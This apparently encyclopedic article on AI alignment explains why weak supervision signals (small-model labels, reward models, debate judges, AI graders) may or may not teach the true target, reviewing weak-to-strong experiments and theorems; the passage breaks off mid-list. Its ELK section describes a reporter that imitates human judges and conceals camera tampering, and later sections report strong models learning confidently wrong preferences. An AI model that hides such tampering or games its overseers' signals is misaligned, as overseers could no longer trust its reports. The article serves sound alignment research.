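# The assumption in AI alignment that weak signals are structurally related to strong ones

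## The cheap signal, the target and the assumption that links them

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Several of its methods train or check a capable system with a signal that is easier to obtain, but less reliable, than the judgement people would like to use. A small model may label examples for a large one, a program that predicts human ratings may replace the raters, or a person who could not have answered a question may decide which of two AI systems argued better about it. These methods all assume that the weak signal is related to the strong judgement closely enough, and in the right way, for a learner to learn the judgement from the signal.

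The target is the judgement or quantity that people want a model to learn or satisfy, such as whether an answer is true or whether a piece of code is safe to run. A cheap signal is any label, score or verdict used in place of the target because the target is too expensive or impossible to obtain. A gold label comes from the target itself or from the best available stand-in for it.

### Why training relies on substitutes

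Part of the reason is money. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert estimates that a small contract for human comparisons of model responses, delivered over about six weeks, costs roughly $500,000. In *Lecture 7* of the accompanying course, Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a verdict from an AI model costs less than a cent.

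The other reason is that people cannot make some judgements reliably, however much they are paid. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what people can do about them. People can perform some tasks themselves, such as classifying an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result. In a third group of tasks, people cannot tell a good result from a bad one even after seeing it, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to follow. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably say whether the code does what the user asked, or whether it is dangerous to run.

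Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions with answers labeled right or wrong.

Preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt a person thought was better. Lambert calls this data a "proxy signal", which developers use because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula. It works partly because people find it far easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. However, the preferred response need not be correct, because the person only has to judge it better than the other one.

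Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train a language model. A reward model first learns from them to score any response, and the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as. The designers would like to maximise the true reward, but they typically do not know it and have to infer it from the comparisons, as *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) notes. In this most familiar alignment method, the rater's choice therefore stands in for what is actually good, and the reward model's score, the proxy reward, stands in for the rater.

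### Four methods and their signals

In weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers fine-tune a strong pretrained model on labels produced by a weaker model and test whether the strong model outperforms its supervisor. The weak supervisor's labels are the cheap signal, the correct answers are the target, and the strong model, called the student, is the learner. The weak model stands in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting they tried, though the students seldom matched a strong model trained on gold labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) rightly calls the finding counterintuitive, since the student is trained to copy the weak model's labels but ends up performing better than the weak model.

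Reward model distillation trains a policy from a reward model without reinforcement learning. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. A policy's implicit reward for a response is measured by how much more probable the policy makes that response than the starting model did. In Fisch and colleagues' version, training adjusts the policy until the difference in implicit reward between two responses matches the difference in the reward model's scores. The scores are the cheap signal, the true reward is the target and the policy is the learner.

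In debate, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win. The cheap signal is the verdict of the judge, who may be much weaker than the debaters, and the target is the correct answer. The link between them depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues state outright and call an empirical matter: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

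AI judges are language models that score, rank or classify the outputs of AI systems. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also calls them "autograders" and observes that few people measure their reliability systematically. When developers feed a judge's verdicts back as reward, the verdict is the cheap signal, a careful human expert's assessment is the target, and the policy is the learner. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, describes a typical division of labour in which programs check whatever has a determinate outcome and language-model judges assess the open-ended qualities that no program can verify. When a judge only produces a benchmark score, there is no learner, but anyone who acts on the score relies on the same link between signal and target.

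### Three strengths of the assumption

People who say that a cheap signal "tracks" the target may mean one of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The weakest version of the assumption is that the signal correlates with the target on the cases at hand. Anyone with some gold labels can check this by counting how often the two agree. An accuracy figure for a supervisor, a reward model or a judge measures only this agreement, before any learner has used the signal.

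A second, stronger claim is that the part of the signal the learner absorbs points towards the target. Some of a supervisor's errors pass into the student and others do not, depending on the student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for students whose output depends linearly on the labels. What such a student gains from a supervisor depends on the supervisor's errors after they have passed through the student's learning rule. In the simplest case, the student filters out errors it cannot represent and fully inherits those it can. The paper constructs two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the supervisors' large errors lie in a direction the student can represent. A supervisor with large errors that the student filters out can therefore be more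 useful than an accurate one. The theorem shows that a supervisor's value as a teacher cannot in general be inferred from its accuracy, though it does not give numbers for language models, because fine-tuning a whole neural network is not linear in this sense.

The strongest version of the assumption adds that the relation holds on new cases and under optimisation pressure. It can fail on new cases even when every training label is correct. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy chess puzzles, all with gold labels. The models did well on the test puzzles on average, but on the hard ones they did no better than before fine-tuning, or slightly worse. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later used on.

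Optimisation is a harsher test because the training itself produces the shift. As a policy learns to earn reward, it moves towards whatever responses score well, including any that score well by mistake. A reward model that ranks ordinary responses correctly may not have been trained on anything like the responses the policy finds after many thousands of updates. In 2023, Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of reward models trained on weak labels, but left for future work whether those models would hold up once reinforcement learning optimised against them.

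Each claim implies the one before it. If a relation holds on new cases and under pressure, then what the learner absorbed already pointed towards the target, and a learner can absorb something that points towards the target only from a signal that carries information about it. The reverse implications fail, the first in Li and Cai's example and the second in the chess puzzles. The four methods need a structural relation, meaning that the part of the signal a learner absorbs also points towards the target on cases nobody checked, but people usually measure correlation.

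### Two supervisors, both 80% accurate

An example shows how much the first two claims can differ. Two supervisors each label 1,000 exam answers as correct or incorrect, and each gets 800 right. The first makes its 200 errors at random, so an answer's content doesn't affect whether its label is wrong. The second mislabels all 200 answers that are longer than a page and labels the rest correctly.

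Suppose a student can recognize similar answers, and all the answers in a family of similar ones deserve the same verdict. With the first supervisor, each label in the family has an 80% chance of being right. If the family has five members, wrong labels outnumber right ones about 6% of the time. With twenty-five members, that happens about 0.04% of the time. A student that goes with the majority in each family will be close to perfect, even though the labels it learned from were only 80% accurate.

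When the second supervisor labels a family of twenty-five long answers for the same student, all twenty-five labels are wrong. The student has no correct majority to learn from, and further examples only increase its confidence in the mistake.

The training objective supports the same conclusion, because training rewards agreement with the labels. With the first supervisor, the rule "give the true verdict" agrees with about 80% of the labels, and no rule based on the content of the answers can expect to do better on new ones. With the second supervisor, the true verdicts also agree with 80% of the labels, but the rule "give the true verdict, and reverse it for long answers" agrees with all of them. Training therefore rewards a capable student for finding that rule, and a student that follows it is exactly as accurate as its supervisor.

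Once the correct verdict is fixed, a random error does not depend on the input or the response, while a systematic error depends on some property of either, such as its length or format. Irving and colleagues made this distinction in passing in 2018, when they wrote that supervised learning cannot go beyond its training data "except by removing unsystematic errors."

Burns and colleagues ran something close to this comparison. On a set of science questions, they built each weak supervisor from a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its predictions perfectly. The students hardly improved on these supervisors. They then trained students on gold labels, flipping some at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, and these students did substantially better than their labels. In a further test on several datasets, they held the error rate fixed and varied only which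 labels were wrong, for example by flipping those of the longest questions. Results differed widely. Students learned the length-based errors quickly, but with random flips they often kept improving throughout training.

Whether a pattern of errors is recognisable depends on the student. For a model too crude to detect length, the second supervisor's errors would act much like noise. A more capable student is better at finding both the truth behind noisy labels and the pattern in a supervisor's mistakes. Averaging out noise also requires enough examples and a student that does not just memorise each label.

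Real signals mix the two kinds of error in different proportions. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early arguments about AI feedback that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated preference data has little noise but more bias. This is folklore more than a measured result, but if it is roughly right, switching from human raters to AI judges replaces errors that a student can average out with errors that it will learn, and a judge's consistency is a poor reason to trust it. For this reason, *Thomson*'s developers screen each judge by checking whether differences between responses stand out from the judge's own scoring noise, and they treat agreement with subject experts as a separate question that the screen cannot answer. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), which tests AI judges on whether sources support the claims that cite them,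 treats disagreement between judges as noise in the reward and suggests combining several judges to reduce it, which should help with the random errors.

### Improving the signal, or generalising beyond it

Researchers have taken two approaches to supervising a system more capable than its supervisor. Scalable oversight tries to strengthen the supervisor. Its methods include debate, splitting a task into parts small enough for a person to check, and having a model criticise its own answers to help a human rater. Ansh writes in a post on the Alignment Forum that the aim is to return to the normal situation in machine learning, where whoever supplies the labels is more capable than the model learning from them. Weak-to-strong generalisation keeps the weak labels and tries to make the strong model generalise well from them. Researchers hope that the strong model can already judge well whether,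 for example, code follows an instruction, so that the labels only have to indicate that this is the judgement wanted.

Ansh sees these as two approaches to one problem and wants researchers to mix them freely. Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong experiments, gives an example in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Researchers would collect human verdicts on debates, then train the most powerful model available to extend those verdicts to debates that no human has judged.

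Both routes depend on the assumption. A footnote to Ansh's post nearly states it for weak-to-strong generalisation: the underlying structure of the data could be easier to learn than the labeller's biases. This will sometimes be true, but it is not true of the supervisor that fails on long answers. Scalable oversight repairs the signal at the source, but a judge's verdict can still be wrong after a good debate, and debaters trained on it will learn whatever wins. Human time is also limited here, so Irving and colleagues proposed that a model trained to predict the human judge should decide most debates, which adds a second cheap signal on top of the first. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists both routes together and asks the same questions about each: when the method works, how large the remaining errors are, and whether an adversary could exploit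 them.

If scalable oversight fails, the error is more likely to be in the verdict, where a thorough enough check might still find it. With weak-to-strong generalisation, the error is in how the student extends the labels to cases that nobody can grade. Leike says that relying on the method in those cases is to some extent a "leap of faith on generalization", which he would rather not take.

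## How a strong model can learn more than its weak supervisor knows

To outperform its weak supervisor, a student model has to disagree with the labels it was trained on, mostly where they are wrong, even though the training data doesn't show which ones are wrong. Large language models often manage this, but researchers haven't settled why, and the proposed explanations make different assumptions about the supervisor's errors.

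### The experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on gold labels for half the data, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on gold labels, which gives a ceiling for its performance.

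The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between its supervisor and this ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (gold-trained strong model − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that weak labels worked as well as gold ones. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that correctly names the object in a photograph 56.6% of the time. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a stronger vision model that had learned from images without any labels. It reached 74.9% when trained on gold labels and 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, a PGR of about 0.42. A student built on a smaller DINO model reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but it reached only 63.7% with gold labels, so its PGR was higher,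 at 0.58. A student with a higher PGR can therefore be less accurate. PGR can also be measured only in experiments where gold labels are available.

The main experiments covered three families of tasks.

| Tasks | What the model predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | One of two labels, such as whether an answer is correct | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap between models |
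| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were close in size | Passing labels up a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Which of two responses a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra next-word training on the responses: 10 to 20 percentage points |

Reward modelling gave the poorest results of the three and is the closest to how developers align models in practice. Burns and colleagues list the difference between its results and those on the language benchmarks as an open question.

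The confidence loss works by letting the student overrule its supervisor. Plain fine-tuning penalises every departure from the weak label. The confidence loss replaces that label with a blend:

training label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 20% chance of being correct, while the student's prediction favours "correct" and is rounded to 1. At α = 0.75 the blended label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training reinforces the student's disagreement with the supervisor. This helps only if the student's prediction is better than the supervisor's label. When student and supervisor were close in size, the confidence loss helped little or did harm. The rounding also requires knowing how common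 each label is. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets, and they set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as correct.

Students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping each run at its best point, which requires gold labels, would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

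Later methods have gone well past the 2023 results on small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same problem within five days, though one of their best methods produced no measurable gain on a production model.

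### Errors the student cannot represent

The simplest explanation of such gains is geometric. Let f be the target, a function that gives every input its true score, and let e be the supervisor's error. The weak label is then g = f + e. Suppose the student can represent only functions in a subspace, a set that contains all sums and multiples of its members. This happens when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a pretrained model.

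If training minimises squared error over unlimited examples, the student ends up at the function in its subspace that lies closest to g, which is called the projection of g. Projection acts on the target and the error separately, so the student learns the part of f inside the subspace plus the part of e inside it. What still separates the student from the target is the part of f it cannot represent and the part of e it can. These two parts are at right angles, so their squares add up:

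student's squared error = (f outside)² + (e inside)²

The supervisor's squared error splits in the same way, into (e inside)² + (e outside)². Subtracting one from the other gives

gain = (e outside)² − (f outside)²

which is the error filtered out minus the target lost. Suppose f lies wholly inside the subspace and the supervisor's squared error is 4. If 3 of that lies outside the subspace, the student's squared error is 1. If only 1 lies outside, it is 3. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases.

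For example, if four exam answers all deserve 10 points and the student cannot tell them apart, it has to give all four the same score. A supervisor that scores them 14, 10, 10 and 10 has an average squared error of 4. The student fits those labels best by giving every answer their average, 11, which reduces the squared error to 1. If the supervisor instead gives all four answers 12 points, its average squared error is still 4, but the student learns to give 12 and has the same error.

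The student can also miss real differences between the answers. Suppose the answers deserve 10, 12, 8 and 10 points, and the supervisor again scores the first one 4 points too high and the rest correctly. The student still gives every answer 11, but its mean squared error is now 3 because it cannot represent these differences.

On this account, a student needs a subspace of functions that contains the target and leaves out the supervisor's errors. Being able to represent more functions is not in itself an advantage, because a student that could represent every function and had unlimited examples would reproduce g exactly and gain nothing.

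A shortage of examples can impose the same kind of limit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses a linear student with the same features and training rule as its supervisor. When trained to convergence on m weakly labelled examples, the student can learn only within the m-dimensional subspace those examples span. With too few labels it misses too much of the target, and with too many it fits the supervisor's noise. In some settings it beats the supervisor only when m lies in a middle range, and sometimes that range splits into two intervals. If the student also has more features than the supervisor, whichever is scarcer, labels or features, controls how much error is filtered out. More weak labels can therefore make a student worse, and the paper cites Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who observed this in large distillation experiments with language models.

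### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version of the result. They call the student's average squared distance from the weak labels the misfit, and they show that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's error is therefore lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit, the amount by which the student fails to fit the supervisor's labels. In the earlier example, the supervisor's squared error was 4, of which 3 lay outside the subspace, so the misfit is 3 and the student's error is 4 − 3 = 1.

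The theorem has four conditions:

- The error is squared error.
- The set of functions available to the student is convex, which means that if the student can represent two functions, it can also represent every weighted average of them.
- The target belongs to that set.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the weak labels over all inputs, not just over a sample.

The result places no condition on the supervisor's errors. Its proof uses the same geometry as the subspace calculation. The lines from the student's solution to the weak labels and to the target meet at an angle of at least ninety degrees, so the squared distance between the weak labels and the target is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student's solution to each. In a subspace, the angle is exactly ninety degrees and the inequality becomes an equality.

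Charikar and colleagues also relax the last two conditions. If the best function available to the student has a squared error of ε, the bound has an extra term of order √ε, and training on a finite sample adds further terms that shrink as the sample grows. Because of the square root, an ε of 0.01 adds a term of order 0.1, which could easily be larger than the gain. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also weakens the convexity condition, which most neural networks violate, by considering weighted combinations of k strong models. This adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

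Misfit is attractive because measuring it takes no gold labels, but it equals the gain only if the student can represent the target. In the exam with true scores of 10, 12, 8 and 10, the weak labels were 14, 12, 8 and 10, and the student gave 11 to every answer. Its misfit is 5, but its gain over the supervisor is only 1. When all the answers deserved 10, both were 3. Part of the disagreement now comes from true differences that the student missed, and the misfit counts these in the same way as errors that it filtered out. The gain cannot exceed the supervisor's error, which is 4, so a misfit of 5 must overstate it, but only someone who knew the supervisor's error could tell.

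### Correct labels among the neighbours

For classification, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give a different explanation in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, based on similarity between examples. Each input has a neighbourhood, such as the set of its fluent paraphrases. Suppose a student usually gives an input and its neighbours the same answer. If it copies a wrong label, it will also tend to give the wrong answer to neighbours that the supervisor labelled correctly, which raises its training loss. Its total loss is lower if it answers the first example correctly, despite the label, so correct labels in effect spread to similar examples that the supervisor got wrong.

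For this to work, the wrongly labelled examples need enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues measure this with an expansion constant c. If c is 0.9, then a group containing half of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among more than 45% of the wrongly labelled ones. Only groups above a certain size have to satisfy this, and only those that correspond to some function the student could learn. When the student is fully consistent within neighbourhoods, and fits the weak labels well enough, the theorem gives

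student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half for each true answer. With inconsistent students, the bound has an extra term. Take a supervisor that errs 20% of the time and a student that disagrees with 20% of its labels. At c = 0.9 the student's error is at most 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.35) = 13%, better than the supervisor. At c = 0.5 the bound is 25%, which guarantees no improvement.

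Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4%, with a measured expansion of 0.85. On positive reviews, the expansion was only 0.50, and the student did slightly worse than the rule, with an error rate of 35% against 33%. The theory had predicted both results, since its bound was below the supervisor's error rate for negative reviews and above it for positive ones. The student could also classify reviews that contained neither word, with error rates of 16% and 29%, although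 it had seen no labels for such reviews.

A different student could have failed to generalize from the same labels. A classifier that only counts words can fit the weak labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", but then it has no basis for classifying text that contains neither word.

The misfit theorem and the neighbourhood theorem both depend on the student being unable to fit the supervisor's errors easily, but they set different conditions on those errors. The misfit theorem guarantees a gain only if some of the error lies outside what the student can represent. The neighbourhood theorem allows errors that follow a fixed rule, as they did in the film reviews, but the errors must be close to correctly labelled examples. The supervisor that mislabels every long answer doesn't meet this condition if paraphrases of a long answer are also long.

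*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes the expansion, in which wrong labels have correct neighbours, to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor recognises, and a hard one, which only the student can learn. The supervisor labels these overlapping examples correctly because of the easy pattern. The student learns the hard pattern from them and can then use it where the easy one is missing. One method that Wen and colleagues' agents found has a similar basis. It keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation, judged partly by whether nearby examples have the same label. It reached a PGR of 0.75.

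*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) traces this process through the training of small neural networks. The data resemble pictures of dogs, with an easy signal (the face) and a hard one (the tail). The supervisor, a linear network, can only guess when a picture shows just the hard signal. The student, a two-layer network, can learn to classify such pictures almost perfectly from the supervisor's labels, provided that enough other pictures contain both signals. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost zero error on new examples while still disagreeing with some of the supervisor's labels. If training continues until it fits every label, it becomes about as inaccurate as the supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in accuracy in language models.

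### What the labels select from pretraining

Other accounts start from the hope that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only have to bring it out. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small model, Falcon-7B, answers questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it names John Wayne. When GPT-3.5 was given some of the small model's pirate answers and asked the same question, it answered in pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman. It took the style from the weak examples and the fact from its own knowledge.

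However, Somerstep and colleagues do not expect ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels to achieve this. In their model, the student can represent the supervisor's bias exactly, so fine-tuning ends in a compromise between that bias and the original model's, and no choice of settings removes both. This is consistent with the more hopeful theorems. The subspace calculation also gives no gain when the student can represent all of the supervisor's error, because the student then filters none of it out. They propose instead that the strong model write new answers to the training questions, with weak examples in the prompt, and then be trained on those answers. This method assumes that the target is a mixture of concepts the strong model already has.

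Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence that weak labels bring out existing knowledge. A linear classifier trained with gold labels on a pretrained model's activations averaged 72% accuracy across a set of language tasks. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier, accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels gave 82%. The weak labels, despite their errors, had made the true answers easier to extract from the model's activations.

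Pretraining seems to help a student outperform its weak supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a target that depends on a single hidden direction in the data, with no simple linear or quadratic trend to reveal it. A student that starts from random weights does not find this direction, even with gold labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Pretraining can place the student close enough to the target that training on weak labels moves it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. The proof guarantees this only within a small angle of the target, which ranges from 0.6 to 6.1 degrees across the three networks they worked out, though in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining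 of two open families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots failed to beat their weak supervisors and later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt. This is good evidence that pretraining matters for language models, although the networks that Oh and colleagues analysed outperformed their supervisors without it.

The most detailed account of how weak labels could pick out a feature is the theorem by Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It concerns a student that learns a reward for one target task while keeping what it knows about others. Besides some technical conditions on the data, it makes four main assumptions:

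- The true reward is a sum of separate components, one per task, and each component depends on the input through a single direction.
- Pretraining has sorted the student's neurons by task and has found, for each task, a small subspace that contains the right direction. It has not found the direction itself.
- The weak model has already learned the target task. All of its neurons point almost exactly along the target direction, and its output is close to the true component of the reward.
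- The student generates its own training inputs, and nearly all of them lie in the subspace for the target task.

Under these conditions, a fixed share of the student's neurons for the target task turn towards the target direction. The number of training examples this takes grows as s^1.5, where s is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the dimension of the whole input apart from logarithmic factors. For a 100-dimensional subspace of a 10,000-dimensional input, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without knowledge of the subspace, even the best possible method would need on the order of 10,000. Pretraining therefore has to narrow the 10,000 dimensions to the right 100 in advance, and it also has to let the student produce inputs of the right kind.

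Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can acquire the feature efficiently and, if the other tasks have more neurons than the target task, keep the features for those tasks largely intact. Their theorem does not show that the student overtakes its supervisor on the target task, where the weak model's own errors and the share of inputs from other tasks limit how precisely the student can align with the target. They also prove that standard fine-tuning makes the student forget tasks whose directions resemble the target's. But their version of standard fine-tuning draws inputs from the whole space and uses the true reward component directly, whereas the weak-to-strong version draws inputs from the subspace and transforms the labels. The better retention comes from those differences, so it does not show that weak labels are better than gold ones.

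### What each proof leaves to be checked

In all of these results, whether a weak signal is good enough depends on the signal, the target and the learner together. Burns and colleagues showed how much the learner matters by adding to every question a sentence that stated the weak supervisor's verdict and asked the student for its own view. The labels and the correct answers stayed the same, but the student could now reproduce every label by copying it from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. In terms of the subspace calculation, the added sentence made the student able to represent the supervisor's errors.

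The theorems' guarantees depend on assumptions about this three-way relation that are hard to verify. Converting misfit into gain requires knowing that the student can represent the target. Applying the feature elicitation theorem requires knowing that the weak model's neurons point in the target direction, which is the direction training is supposed to find. Expansion is easier to test. Lang and colleagues proved that a finite sample is enough to estimate it, although they had to approximate the worst case in that sample because finding it exactly is computationally intractable. But their procedure needs true labels to separate the examples the supervisor got right from those it got wrong.

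Success with small models as supervisors is only partial evidence that the assumptions will hold for human supervisors. The small models in the 2023 experiments made mistakes that were hard for large models to imitate. Human mistakes may be much easier to imitate, because pretraining on human writing teaches a model to predict what people will say. Burns and colleagues warn that this difference may have inflated their results. If a student model can predict its human supervisors' errors, fine-tuning on their labels may teach it to repeat them.

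## Where weak-to-strong training has failed to carry over

A student that fits its supervisor's labels may have learned to give either the true answer or the answer its supervisor would give. It can be impossible to tell which from the training data. The two answers differ in cases the supervisor gets wrong, where people most need the student to be right.

### Predicting the supervisor instead of the truth

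Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. A prediction model inside the system forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system takes actions whose forecast video people would judge to be good. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. To forecast that video correctly, the prediction model must in some form represent the swap or the tampering.

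The owners would like to get at this information. They could add a reporter, a component that reads the prediction model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in situations people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

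- The direct translator converts the prediction model's own picture of events into human terms and reports that.
- The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude, and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer wherever a person would reach the correct conclusion. If people answer all 1,000 training questions correctly, both reporters match every label and have the same training loss. If a misleading camera angle causes people to get 20 answers wrong, the simulator still matches every label but the translator misses those 20, so training favours the simulator. Correcting the 20 labels only makes the losses equal again. The simulator gains this advantage only from systematic errors, like those of the supervisor that mislabelled every long answer.

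When the direct translator and the human simulator are tied in training, the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that this would be the direct translator, because the prediction model already represents the situation. But translating the model's concepts into human ones could also be harder than imitating a person's reasoning. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a possible remedy, which is to reward reporters for giving answers that are hard to predict or that change with the prediction model's internal state. A human simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the events that a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers would vary but still not reveal the tampering.

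This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can construct one plausible situation in which it fails, so they do not estimate how often real students learn to simulate their supervisors. The 2025 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* warns that a deliberately misaligned supervisor could pass its misalignment to a strong model in a similar way, but does not test this. Experiments have measured several other ways that weak-to-strong training can fail.

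### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A weak supervisor can mislead a strong student even when it makes no recognisable mistake for the student to copy. If the weak model cannot tell which of two responses is better, its labels are close to random, but a strong model trained on them may still learn a confident preference.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured the share of the strong model's errors in which it was confidently wrong and the weak model was uncertain. They compared the probabilities that a model gives to two responses, averaged over their words, and turned the difference into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means that the model favours the response people preferred. They counted the strong model as confidently wrong below 0.25 and the weak model as uncertain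 between 0.25 and 0.75.

The weak models learned from human preferences, either by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses or by RLHF. They then labelled new pairs of responses for the strong models, which learned from those labels either by fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning with a reward model. All the models were from the Llama family, and both datasets mainly concerned harmlessness.

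| Training of the weak model | Training of the strong model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

With the same dataset and weak model, training the strong model by reinforcement learning always produced a larger share of these errors than fine-tuning it. The effect of the weak model's own training was less consistent. Among strong models trained by reinforcement learning, those supervised by an RLHF-trained weak model did worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, while those supervised by a fine-tuned one did worse on HH-RLHF. Osooli and colleagues conclude that these failures depend on where the weak model is uncertain as well as on the strong model.

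They call the failures "deception", although the measure does not concern intent. It is also a share of errors, so it does not show how many errors a model made. The best predictor they found was the variance of the strong model's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the eight settings. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because scores that all stay close to 0.5 cannot fall below 0.25. The band for the weak model is also wide, so some of these cases may reflect the strong model's overconfidence more than the weak model's ignorance.

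### Students that meet different cases

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model trained on weak labels from one preference dataset still works on another of the same broad kind. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one. Three datasets covered helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three covered harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

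Le and colleagues split each dataset between the supervisor and the student, as in the 2023 experiments. They tested the student on unseen pairs from the same dataset and, without further training, on the other two datasets of the same kind. The datasets differ in several ways at once. Preferred responses average 56 tokens (pieces of words) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. People supplied the preferences in both of these datasets, and GPT-4 supplied them in UltraFeedback.

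Le and colleagues used three measures besides PGR:

- The home gain is the student's accuracy minus the weak supervisor's on the dataset that supplied the training data.
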